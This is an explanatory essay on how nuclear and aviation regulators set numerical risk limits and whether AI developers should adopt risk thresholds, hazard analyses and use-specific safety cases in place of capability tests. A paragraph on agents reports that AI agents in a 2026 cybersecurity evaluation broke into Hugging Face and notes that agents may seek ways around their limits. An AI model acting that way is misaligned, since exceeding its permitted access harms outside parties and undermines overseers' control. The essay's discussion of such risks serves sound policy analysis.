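# Safety engineers on numerical risk limits for AI

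## How nuclear and aviation regulators set limits on risk

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation decide in advance how much risk they will accept, often as a number, and companies must then show that a plant or an aircraft stays within that limit. Some safety engineers, most prominently Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argue that AI developers have skipped this step and instead test what their models can do. Defenders of the developers' approach reply that nobody can yet estimate the probability of harm from a general-purpose AI model well enough to act on the estimate.

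Engineers use some everyday words more strictly than most people do. A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm, such as a corroded pipe or a fault in an autopilot's software. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Risk tolerance is how much risk a society or person is willing to bear. A risk threshold is a stated limit on likelihood and severity, above which somebody has to act.

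In 1969, Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, set out one of the first formal frameworks for judging such risks. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) recount in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that Starr gave experts the job of estimating how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. He treated how much of that risk to accept as a question of public values, and thought that in a democracy the expert's job ends with the estimate. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers now both estimate the risk and decide how much of it to accept.

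### The British nuclear limits

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear safety in Great Britain, lists its limits in pairs in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). If accidents at a site give a person living at its fence more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in any year, ONR treats the risk as unacceptable. Below 1 in a million, it treats the risk as broadly acceptable and generally stops pressing for improvements. The same two figures apply to workers on the site. For an accident that kills 100 or more people, at once or over time, ONR's limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance a year, and its objective is 1 in 10 million.

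Most nuclear activity falls between the two figures, in the band that ONR calls tolerable. A tolerable risk is one that people live with for some benefit while expecting somebody to keep working on it, unlike an acceptable risk, which they are content to leave as it is. In the tolerable band, ONR concentrates on whether the operator has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Strictly, the law imposes that duty at every level of risk, even below 1 in a million. Most of the numbers are ONR policy, meant to guide where inspectors spend their time. Only those that come from radiation dose regulations are legally binding.

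Accidents are too rare for anyone to check a limit like 1 in 100,000 a year against accident records. Engineers rely on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), modeling the chains of events that lead to an accident and combining the probabilities of the events in each chain. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) traces the method to a study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. The study's analysts estimated the chance that a reactor core would melt, then the chance that radiation would escape the containment building, then the resulting illness and deaths. They had poor data on equipment reliability and left out some causes of accidents, including earthquakes. The NRC backed away from the study in 1979.

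Then, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in a type of accident that analysts had ranked among the most probable. Probabilistic risk assessment came back into favour. But the operators had also shut off their most important safety system because they misread what was happening, and the analysts had not properly allowed for that kind of human error. The accident supports the method, but it also shows that a careful estimate can miss a large part of the risk.

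### What counts as a reasonable cost

The ALARP test goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The judges held that an employer could refuse a safety measure only if the "money, time or trouble" of reducing the risk was grossly out of proportion to the risk itself.

Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, which is 0.1 expected deaths a year. A new safety system would halve that chance, preventing 0.05 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that preventing one death is valued at £2 million. The system's benefit is then worth £100,000 a year, and under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the operator would reject the system if it cost more than that. Under ALARP, the operator multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor. With a factor of ten, the operator must buy the system unless it costs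 more than £1 million a year.

No court has set a value for that factor. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, last revised in October 2025, gives inspectors the figures that John Locke, a former head of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggested at a public inquiry in the 1980s. Locke proposed up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher ones. A company's ability to pay is irrelevant, but profit lost while the plant is idle counts as a cost.

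The calculation understates the problem at the plant in the example. The plant exceeds ONR's limit for accidents with 100 or more deaths by a factor of ten, and would still exceed it by a factor of five with the new system in place. ONR would consider closing it, and would let it run only if the operator showed that no reasonably practicable improvement was available in the short term. For a plant exactly at the limit, halving the risk would justify spending up to £100,000 a year. At the lower objective of 1 in 10 million, halving the risk would be worth £100 a year before any multiplier, which helps explain why ONR stops pressing for improvements at that level.

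Most ALARP decisions don't involve a calculation like this. ONR expects an operator to start from established good practice, then ask what more it could do and why it should not do it. A cost-benefit analysis may support the answer but is never enough on its own. For a novel technology, good practice is only a starting point, and the operator has to argue more of the case from first principles.

### One in a billion flight hours

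Aviation regulators permit a lower probability of failure when the effects would be worse. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the limits for large passenger aircraft in the United States. Each limit is an average probability per flight hour for a single "failure condition", such as the loss of all flight controls.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
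|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure has humbler origins than its precision suggests. British officials worked it out for Concorde and the rules that followed. They reckoned that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and they blamed the aircraft's own systems for roughly a tenth of them. On that basis, all system failures together should cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours. To check that total, somebody would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft together, which the officials found impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft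 had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

(1 in 1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

*AMJ 25.1309*, older guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities of Europe, says that the 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed under these rules have proved acceptably safe in service, but it warns against treating the figure as a goal for the accident rate. Meeting the number is also not enough to win approval. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer thinks it is, and a calculation alone will generally not persuade the FAA that a catastrophe is improbable enough.

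Khlaaf and Myers West write that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. That part of their argument fits poorly with the one-in-a-billion figure, which officials derived by dividing the accident rate of the day. Still, the figure was public, it was set before any later aircraft came up for approval, and manufacturers could not pick their own. Those features may be the more useful precedent for the argument about AI.

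Manufacturers show that they comply by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures, rather than by flying a billion hours. If a hidden fault is present one time in 1,000, and the second failure that would turn it into a disaster happens once in a million flight hours, the combination should happen once in a billion flight hours. This calculation works only if the two failures are independent, so analysts also have to search for anything that could cause both, such as a fire in a compartment that houses both units.

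Regulators do not set numerical limits for every risk. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. It also exempts emergency exits and lighting from the probability limits, because evacuations vary too much for their probabilities to be estimated. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. ONR does not apply its numerical framework to sabotage or theft, on the grounds that an intelligent adversary plans, so the likelihood of an attack cannot be estimated like that of an equipment fault. This exception matters for AI because much of the harm people fear would come from deliberate misuse of a model.

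### Software and the failures nobody can count

Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers following it assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), according to how reliable the function needs to be. The middle column below applies to functions needed less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the right-hand column to those in frequent or constant use.

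| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical vessel rises to a dangerous level once every ten years, and the vessel will burst unless a shutdown system works. The company has limited the chance of a burst to 5 in 100,000 a year. Dividing that limit (0.00005) by the yearly frequency of dangerous pressure (0.1) gives 0.0005, so the shutdown system may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3. The engineer needs the limit on harm to calculate how reliable the equipment must be.

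Engineers can check such a figure against data for a valve or a relay. These parts fail randomly, from physical wear or chance, and a manufacturer can measure the failure rate across thousands of identical units. Software does not wear out, and its failures are systematic, meaning that they are built into the design and recur whenever the triggering conditions do. A second copy of the program offers no protection because it contains the same mistake. The FAA similarly distinguishes "failures" from "errors", and concedes that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems. Ordinary testing also cannot demonstrate rates as low as one failure in a billion hours.

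The standards therefore set different levels of rigor for software development. Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, developers assign each program a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have. At level A, for catastrophic effects, they must meet 71 objectives, and their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. At level C, for major effects, the tests need only run every statement in the code. Level E has no objectives. IEC 61508 works similarly, with more demanding development methods at each higher SIL.

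None of this produces a measured failure rate. Engineers use judgement and past experience to infer from the care taken that few dangerous faults remain. Sceptics of numerical limits for AI can fairly point out that aviation does not hold its software to a measured failure rate. But the severity of the possible harm still determines how rigorous the developers must be, and the rest of the aircraft must still meet the limit.

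Companies bring the analysis together in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. British nuclear sites must have an adequate safety case as a condition of their licence. Guerra and Khlaaf insist that the paperwork is secondary, and that operators produce it to understand and control the risks they are responsible for.

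### The quarrel over the nuclear limits

People disagree about whether these limits make sense, even in the nuclear industry. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider two foundations of radiation protection. One is the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The other is ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", which ONR regards as essentially the same test as ALARP. The order also gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor.

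*The bad science behind expensive nuclear* (Works in Progress, 2025) sets out the critics' case at length. It argues that cells repair radiation damage, so a small dose every day should do less harm than the same total all at once. A study of more than 372,000 American shipyard workers found no extra cancer from radiation, and neither have studies in Kerala, India, where natural background radiation in some places is more than ten times the world average. Meanwhile, regulation keeps adding to costs. When GE Hitachi applied to build reactors in Wales, ONR wanted filters on every ventilation duct in the reactor and turbine building, partly to improve the system's performance in an accident and partly to reduce routine exposure. By the company's figures, the filters would reduce exposure by 0.0001 millisieverts a year, about the dose from eating a banana.

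Guerra and Khlaaf answer that critics pick the studies that suit them. The international bodies that review all the evidence still recommend LNT, and the rival models lack solid human data at low doses. They also say that critics misdescribe ALARA, which asks for a sensible balance of risk and cost and has never required the lowest possible dose. They would keep ALARA and correct how it is applied where regulators or companies are too cautious. They worry more about the motive for the change. AI companies want between five and fifty gigawatts of extra power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that officials in a hurry will understate the harm from a radiation release, and that designers will then build weaker protection against accidents.

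Biological research is unlikely to settle this question soon. A survey of some 300,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer rose in line with dose, but Works in Progress attributes this to differences in income and lifestyle between office staff and manual workers. At doses this small, such differences can easily outweigh any effect of the radiation.

But the Welsh filters look odd even if LNT is right. On the usual assumption that one sievert adds about 5 percent to a person's chance of fatal cancer, 0.0001 millisieverts adds 5 in a billion. At £2 million a death, sparing 10,000 people that dose is worth £100 a year, or £1,000 with a disproportion factor of ten. Either the accident argument justified the filters or somebody misapplied the test. Works in Progress suggests that misapplication might go uncorrected because a company that objects has to challenge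 the regulator whose licence it needs. That is a serious complaint about how the system runs, but a much weaker objection to numerical limits, since working out the numbers reveals the problem.

In Britain the argument has centred on how to interpret "reasonably practicable". The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported in August of that year that current interpretations encourage risk aversion and add to cost and delay. In its final report, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the taskforce wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to define the national standard for tolerable risk. Ministers backed all 47 of its recommendations in March 2026 and told the UK Parliament that an independent panel of experts would review how regulators interpret the tolerability framework. Starr might have approved of elected politicians setting the standard, although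 these ministers also want reactors built. In 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), lawyers asked how much the reform might reduce regulators' independence.

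## Khlaaf's case for assessing AI systems by their use

Khlaaf earned her doctorate from University College London in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software. Her AI Now Institute staff profile, *Heidy Khlaaf*, lists safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants, under standards that include IEC 61508 and DO-178C. According to the AI Now Institute's interview *How AI Safety Took a Backseat to Military Money*, she was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021. There she worked on risk assessment for Codex, a model that writes computer code. She later directed the AI assurance team at Trail of Bits, a New York security company, and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist.

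In March 2023 Trail of Bits published Khlaaf's proposal for assessing AI, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023). The company was launching a service to do such assessments, which it announced in *We need a new way to measure AI security*. In the paper, Khlaaf criticizes how people in AI had borrowed the words and tools of safety engineering. Numerical limits are a small part of it. She proposes no failure rate for AI and mentions ALARP only in passing. She wrote before AI developers had published their policies on capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards.

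### Alignment and safety

AI researchers sometimes use "safety" to mean alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement, which in engineering means a statement of what a system should do to satisfy the people it serves. Safety means keeping the system from harming people, property or the environment. Engineers analyse it separately because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt someone. For example, a self-driving car can meet the requirement of taking its passenger to the right address but pass dangerously close to cyclists on the way. Khlaaf complains that developers who merge the two can call a system safe because it does what they meant it to do.

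An alignment researcher could reply that the field spends much of its time on badly specified intent, such as an objective that leaves out the safety of cyclists. A properly aligned car would keep its distance from them, since human values presumably include not injuring people. That is a fair answer to Khlaaf's definition, but her practical point still holds. Even a developer with excellent values has to find out which harms are likely in a particular use, how bad they would be and what would prevent them, and none of this can be worked out from the goal.

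In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI listed alignment as one of six sources of hazard for Codex, alongside others such as system design, legal oversight and economic effects. This suggests that misalignment is one of several ways a system can become dangerous, and that a safety analysis has to cover the others too. That view is more useful than Khlaaf's later insistence that alignment is not a branch of safety.

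### Borrowed methods

Some researchers had suggested auditing AI with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list a machine's parts, ask how each could fail and trace the consequences. The method suits parts that fail randomly. Khlaaf objects that a learned model's failures are systematic, like those of other software, even if a language model's varying answers to the same question look random. Engineers using FMEA also examine each part separately, so they can miss an accident in which every part worked as designed. She would still use FMEA for hardware, as part of a broader analysis.

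Methods from computer security have a different limitation, because they are designed to protect a system from hostile outsiders, whereas safety engineering is meant to protect the outside world from the system. Advocates of AI "bug bounties", which pay outsiders to find flaws, wanted to rank harms using scores like those security teams give vulnerabilities. Khlaaf answers that such scores are subjective even in security, and that they cover only individual flaws, not the design that produced them.

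Khlaaf also objects to how the term "red teaming" is used in AI. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs and updating it afterwards, which Khlaaf would call stress testing. She worries that the security term will lead people to think the exercise is more rigorous than it is. Finding a harmful output can reveal a hazard, but it doesn't show how likely someone is to be harmed in a particular use. The exercise is still useful, and Khlaaf and colleagues recommended red teaming in 2022 to check whether safeguards worked.

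Khlaaf thinks software safety comes closest to what AI needs, but she doubts that its methods transfer directly. They start from a tolerable risk for each hazard, as in the pressure-vessel example, and she thinks this is hard to set for learned models because their failures are too novel and unpredictable to quantify. Here she conflates setting a limit with showing that a system meets it, which Starr treated as separate tasks. The public can decide how many missed cancers it will tolerate before anyone knows how many a classifier will miss. The difficulty comes later, when an engineer has to show that the classifier stays within that limit. Khlaaf says that estimating likelihoods is outside the scope of her paper.

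These models are also harder to check than conventional software because their behaviour comes largely from data. Programmers write a conventional program's behaviour, so reviewers can inspect it and sometimes prove things about it. An AI developer writes the procedure by which a model learns, and this design determines, in Khlaaf's words, "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Careful development of the kind DO-178C demands therefore gives much less assurance about a model. It still helps with the ordinary software around the model, where an invalid number has caused uncontrolled acceleration. For the model itself, Khlaaf wants the same care to extend to the data, including where it came from.

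### One assessment for each use

Khlaaf's remedy comes from self-driving cars, whose developers define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the car should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf wants an ODD for every AI system, covering its application, the people involved, how harm could arise, the characteristics (such as race or age) that could expose people to discrimination, and the assets at stake. A general-purpose model intended for several applications needs a separate risk assessment for each.

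She compares this with type certification in aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. Nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for all purposes, and she thinks it is unproductive to insist on first working out how to do so for AI.

One of Khlaaf's examples is a neural network that detects skin cancer. The hazard is training data that does not properly represent some groups of patients. It leads to harm when somebody uses the classifier on skin that isn't white, because the classifier may label a cancer benign or miss it. Khlaaf records the application as human health, the person involved as the end user, the route as training data and the relevant characteristic as race. She rates the hazard 2B, where 2 stands for critical severity and B for probable.

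What a developer should do about a 2B is clearer from the Codex study. Khlaaf and colleagues started from a US military standard, MIL-STD-882E, and attached a decision to each combination of severity and frequency:

| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
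| Critical (2) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| Major (3) | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
| Minor (4) | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means that the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. "Undesirable" means that upper management decides whether to accept the risk.

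By that table, the skin-cancer classifier has to come out of service. Khlaaf left the columns for mitigations and the revised index blank, but one possible mitigation would be for the developer to collect more images of darker skin, retrain the classifier and measure how often it misses cancers on each skin tone. If the misses became occasional, the index would fall to 2C, and if they became remote, to 2D. Both ratings would still require a management decision, and the risk would become acceptable with review only at 2E. The number would stay at 2 because each missed cancer would be as serious as before. The developer could also restrict the ODD to patients with light skin, which would remove the trigger but exclude everyone else.

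The rating is debatable because a missed melanoma can kill, and the scale puts death in category 1. If the retrained classifier still missed cancers occasionally, an assessor who chose category 1 would have to keep it out of use, while one who chose category 2 could pass the decision to management. Khlaaf also gives no data to support the B.

### What the Codex team did with the index

The military standard's severity categories were too narrow for language models, so Khlaaf and colleagues added harms such as manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination. Their definition of "critical" referred to harm that might put several people in hospital. In 2023 Khlaaf loosened this to mental or physical harm, so the harm done by a biased classifier can more easily count as critical.

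The Codex team did fill in the later columns. One hazard was that Codex would write biased code, such as an application that assumes gender is binary and so misgenders some users. Another was that it would respond to buggy code by adding more bugs. The team rated both hazards 2B and expected them to fall to 2C with measures such as blocking certain outputs and running security checks on the code. No measurements supported those reductions, and the team conceded that the effect of each mitigation was still an open question.

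A 2C rating also leaves the decision to upper management, in this case the managers of the company selling the model. Khlaaf and Myers West later objected to this arrangement. The team suggested using ALARP to choose among mitigations, but described it as balancing benefits against costs, which is a looser test than the gross disproportion test that British regulators apply.

The team considered whether malicious groups could use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems. They rated this risk 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks and struggled with problems involving four or more interdependent variables. Later models far exceed that limit, and the team had rightly called for continuous re-evaluation. They had also tested the model's capabilities before assessing its risks, reasoning that nobody yet understood how such models fail.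 Khlaaf can consistently accept capability tests as one input to a risk assessment while objecting when developers substitute them for one.

### General-purpose models and agents

The remedy gets unwieldy when a model has no fixed use. Khlaaf asks assessors to go through every category of the ODD and consider how the categories interact. Her basic lists contain 17 applications, 8 kinds of people, 6 routes to harm, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset:

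17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 108,528 combinations

Most of these would be trivial, and considering only one application reduces the total to 6,384. That might be manageable for a skin-cancer classifier, but nobody could repeat the process for everything people type into a chatbot.

Khlaaf would presumably answer that nobody has to, and that a company should assess the uses it intends, one at a time. But then a chatbot open to the public would have no approval for most of what its users do with it, and she doesn't say whether it should stay on the market. Limits on use would also be hard to enforce. An aviation authority can ground an aircraft that flies outside its approved conditions, but anyone can photograph a mole and ask a general chatbot about it.

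The ODD looks more practical for the organisation that deploys a model. A hospital buying a general model to sort skin photographs knows its patients, its staff and how it intends to use the model. It could carry out Khlaaf's assessment if the developer told it enough about the training data.

Deliberate misuse is harder to fit into this approach, since seeking help with a weapon is outside every intended use. An assessor can list misuse as a hazard, as the Codex team did, but a narrow ODD won't stop it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) instead allows the context of a safety case to be open-ended deployment to many users, defined by who can access the model and how. This could work if the developer can show that the model wouldn't help an attacker much in any setting. However, this broader approach would not have caught the problem with the skin-cancer classifier, which was dangerous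 for some patients and not others.

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A developer can define an agent's ODD quite concretely, as the networks, accounts and tools it may use. But an agent, unlike a self-driving car, might look for ways around its limits while pursuing a task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a response that appears in the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*, Khlaaf said ordinary security engineering would have stopped them well before they reached the company's data. If so, writing down an agent's limits does little good without technical barriers to enforce them.

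### Small failures and large ones

Khlaaf made the argument to a wider audience in an October 2023 essay for TIME, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (Khlaaf, 2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for a federal agency to license models above a certain level of capability, but had also said the European Union's AI Act would be "over-regulating". Khlaaf thought companies that invoked nuclear dangers should accept nuclear standards for the systems they already sold.

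Khlaaf points out that nuclear regulators control the fuel, the hardware, the software and even the concrete. None of these could cause a nuclear catastrophe alone, but small failures can compound. Outside the industry, she cites the Northeast blackout of 2003, which she traces to a minuscule software bug. She concludes that developers cannot set aside today's harms, such as discrimination and cheaper cyberattacks, while they prepare for human extinction. She argues that they have no technical basis for controlling larger harms if they can't trace and control the smaller ones.

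This is a good argument for a common discipline but a weaker one for identical controls. Access limits, incident reports and independent audits could help with both kinds of harm. But adding images of darker skin to a training set would not stop a model from helping someone make a bioweapon. A developer could also fix every present harm and still miss a danger that appears only in more capable models.

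Khlaaf regards extinction from AI as hypothetical, and in September 2026 the AI Now Institute quoted her as saying that scientific claims about it must be falsifiable. The engineering argument doesn't depend on that view, since someone who fears extinction has, if anything, more reason to want a thorough hazard analysis. Khlaaf also didn't want Altman's licences, because she thought a general licensing scheme would cover ordinary software and leave the technology to a privileged few. She preferred to apply nuclear methods to high-risk uses.

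### Other safety engineers

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology reaches a similar position, drawing on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) treats safety as a property of the whole system of machines, people and institutions. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. American investigators acknowledged errors by both drivers, but they also faulted a design that let Tesla drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe suggests either making the vision system detect crossing lorries or restricting it, much as an ODD would, to situations where its mistakes cannot create a hazard.

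Dobbe is warier of probability than Khlaaf, who ranks hazards by likelihood and severity. Following Leveson, Dobbe would rather specify what a system must never do and build in controls that enforce those limits. This avoids ratings like the unexplained B, but it gives a developer little help deciding which protection to fund first or when to stop adding more. Dobbe is also blunter about general-purpose models, calling "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025).

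A group at the University of York that includes Ibrahim Habli and John McDermid wants a safety case for the whole system in which a model operates. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that recommends treatment for sepsis. One clinical hazard is that the software will suggest a drug that raises blood pressure when the patient's blood pressure is already high. Developers can penalise the model for this during training, and the safety case should let a reviewer trace the penalty back to the hazard.

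Like Khlaaf, the York group ties risk to use. Even a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon does no harm by itself, they argue, because the novice also needs the intention and the materials. But they give developers' own methods a larger role than she does, counting capability evaluations, audits and red teaming as evidence in the part of the safety case that deals with the model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have also become prominent in leading developers' own policies. Habli and colleagues call the work on dangerous capabilities essential, but object that it considers models apart from the places where people will use them. They also acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation, and that industries have adopted them mostly because they seem sensible.

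## Capability thresholds and the objections to them

Leading AI developers mostly decide when a model needs stronger safeguards by testing what it can do. They set out the capability thresholds that trigger these safeguards in frontier safety frameworks, which are their published policies on severe risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has a threshold for models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these models, Anthropic promises filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users only, and continued efforts to find ways around the filters before attackers do.

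### The case for measuring capabilities

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, defended capability thresholds but conceded much of the engineers' case. They prefer risk thresholds in principle, because a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm addresses what society cares about. A company can also state such limits in the same unit for cyberattacks and bioweapons, and so avoid spending heavily on the smaller danger. Setting the limit in advance also prevents the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

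A risk threshold is only useful to someone who can estimate the risk, and Koessler and colleagues thought estimates for AI were too unreliable. There had been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant information was split between companies, which knew about their models, and governments, which had intelligence about attackers. Capability tests gave much less uncertain results. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

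Suppose that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 1 in 10,000 a year. If a regulator lets a model add at most another 1 in 10,000, the model may at most double each group's chance. The capability threshold should then be set at that doubling, and a developer could look for it by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. But if 100 groups are trying, the same limit lets the model raise each group's chance by only a tenth. The right threshold therefore depends on how many groups are trying, which the developer doesn't know.

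Three companies had published such policies when Koessler and colleagues wrote, and twelve had by the end of 2025. Some capabilities have since become harder to measure. Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to cross it is for automation to double the pace of progress. If computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would then improve 81-fold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out an earlier threshold for AI research required more subjective assessments than it would like.

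Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the current threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The 2024 argument assumed that a test would give a fairly clear answer. It is still reasonable to hope for that when testing a narrow task, but much less so when measuring the pace of a whole field.

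### Missing likelihoods

In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West objected that a capability is not a hazard in the engineering sense. Engineers look for how a particular system could hurt someone, whereas developers ask what a model could do if somebody misused it or it acted on its own. A capability threshold also includes no estimate of how likely harm is.

The first half of this objection is weaker than the second. If a hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm, a public chatbot's ability to guide a novice through making a weapon seems to qualify. Khlaaf's team at OpenAI put weapons on its list of hazards for Codex. Khlaaf and Myers West also accept that capability tests can be constructive when people apply systematic safety thinking to them.

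The complaint about likelihood is harder to answer, and Koessler and colleagues largely share it. They observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could possibly cause a catastrophe. They worried that this would make thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences. A company can also set a threshold too high if it underestimates how many people will attempt an attack.

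METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that capability and risk can diverge. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July 2026 was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Defenders of the threshold can fairly reply that an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, but this means that knowing a model has crossed it does little to help the public judge how much danger it faces.

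A single capability threshold also causes problems if risk rises gradually with capability. For example, four generations of a model might add 1, 2, 4 and 8 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of some disaster. If the developer sets its threshold between the third and fourth, and the safeguards it adds above that threshold remove 90 percent of the risk, the fourth model adds 0.8 in 100,000. The third, which gets no extra safeguards, adds 4 in 100,000, five times as much.

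With a risk threshold of 3 in 100,000, the developer would have had to act on the third model. It would also have to act if the model stayed the same but ten times as many people could use it, or if a new laboratory technique made the remaining steps easier. A company could still stop reducing risk once it got just below the threshold. The ALARP duty in British nuclear regulation addresses this problem because it applies even below the limit. Some AI developers partly address it by using several capability thresholds with increasingly strict safeguards.

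### General tests and particular uses

Khlaaf and Myers West are most concerned about military uses. They argue that a model's score on general tasks is weak evidence of whether it is fit for command and control or for choosing targets. Their main example is the Israeli military's use of language models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic communications, which then helped to identify targets. These models are less accurate in Arabic than in English. Errors also accumulate when one system's output feeds the next. If transcription, translation and identification were each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time.

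They also criticise the US Department of Defense's Task Force Lima. They say it was set up to work out how to evaluate such models for defence, but turned to general capability evaluation instead of established military safety practice.

Capability thresholds are meant to detect whether a model could help someone do great harm, not to show that it is good enough for a job. In cases of misuse, the attacker chooses the setting. If skilled testers can't get useful help with a weapon from a model that has no safeguards, an ordinary user probably can't either, wherever the company deploys it. So a general test can provide evidence of safety against misuse as long as the model fails it. Once the model passes, the developer has to show that the safeguards work, and whether they do depends on who has access to the model and how.

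Capability thresholds do not help a commander or a hospital decide whether a model is safe for their use. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, and the company deals with other harms elsewhere, so a model could satisfy every threshold in the policy and still mistranslate an intercepted call. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a buyer needs separate evidence for each safety-critical use. They also reject average human performance as the standard for that evidence, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

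### Safety cases and targets

Engineers write a safety case to show that a system meets a limit somebody has already set. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse developers of reversing this order. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, described using a safety case to choose a target for the robustness of its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West object that the company uses the same exercise to set the target and to show that it has met it. They also complain that developers promise to avoid "catastrophe" without defining it.

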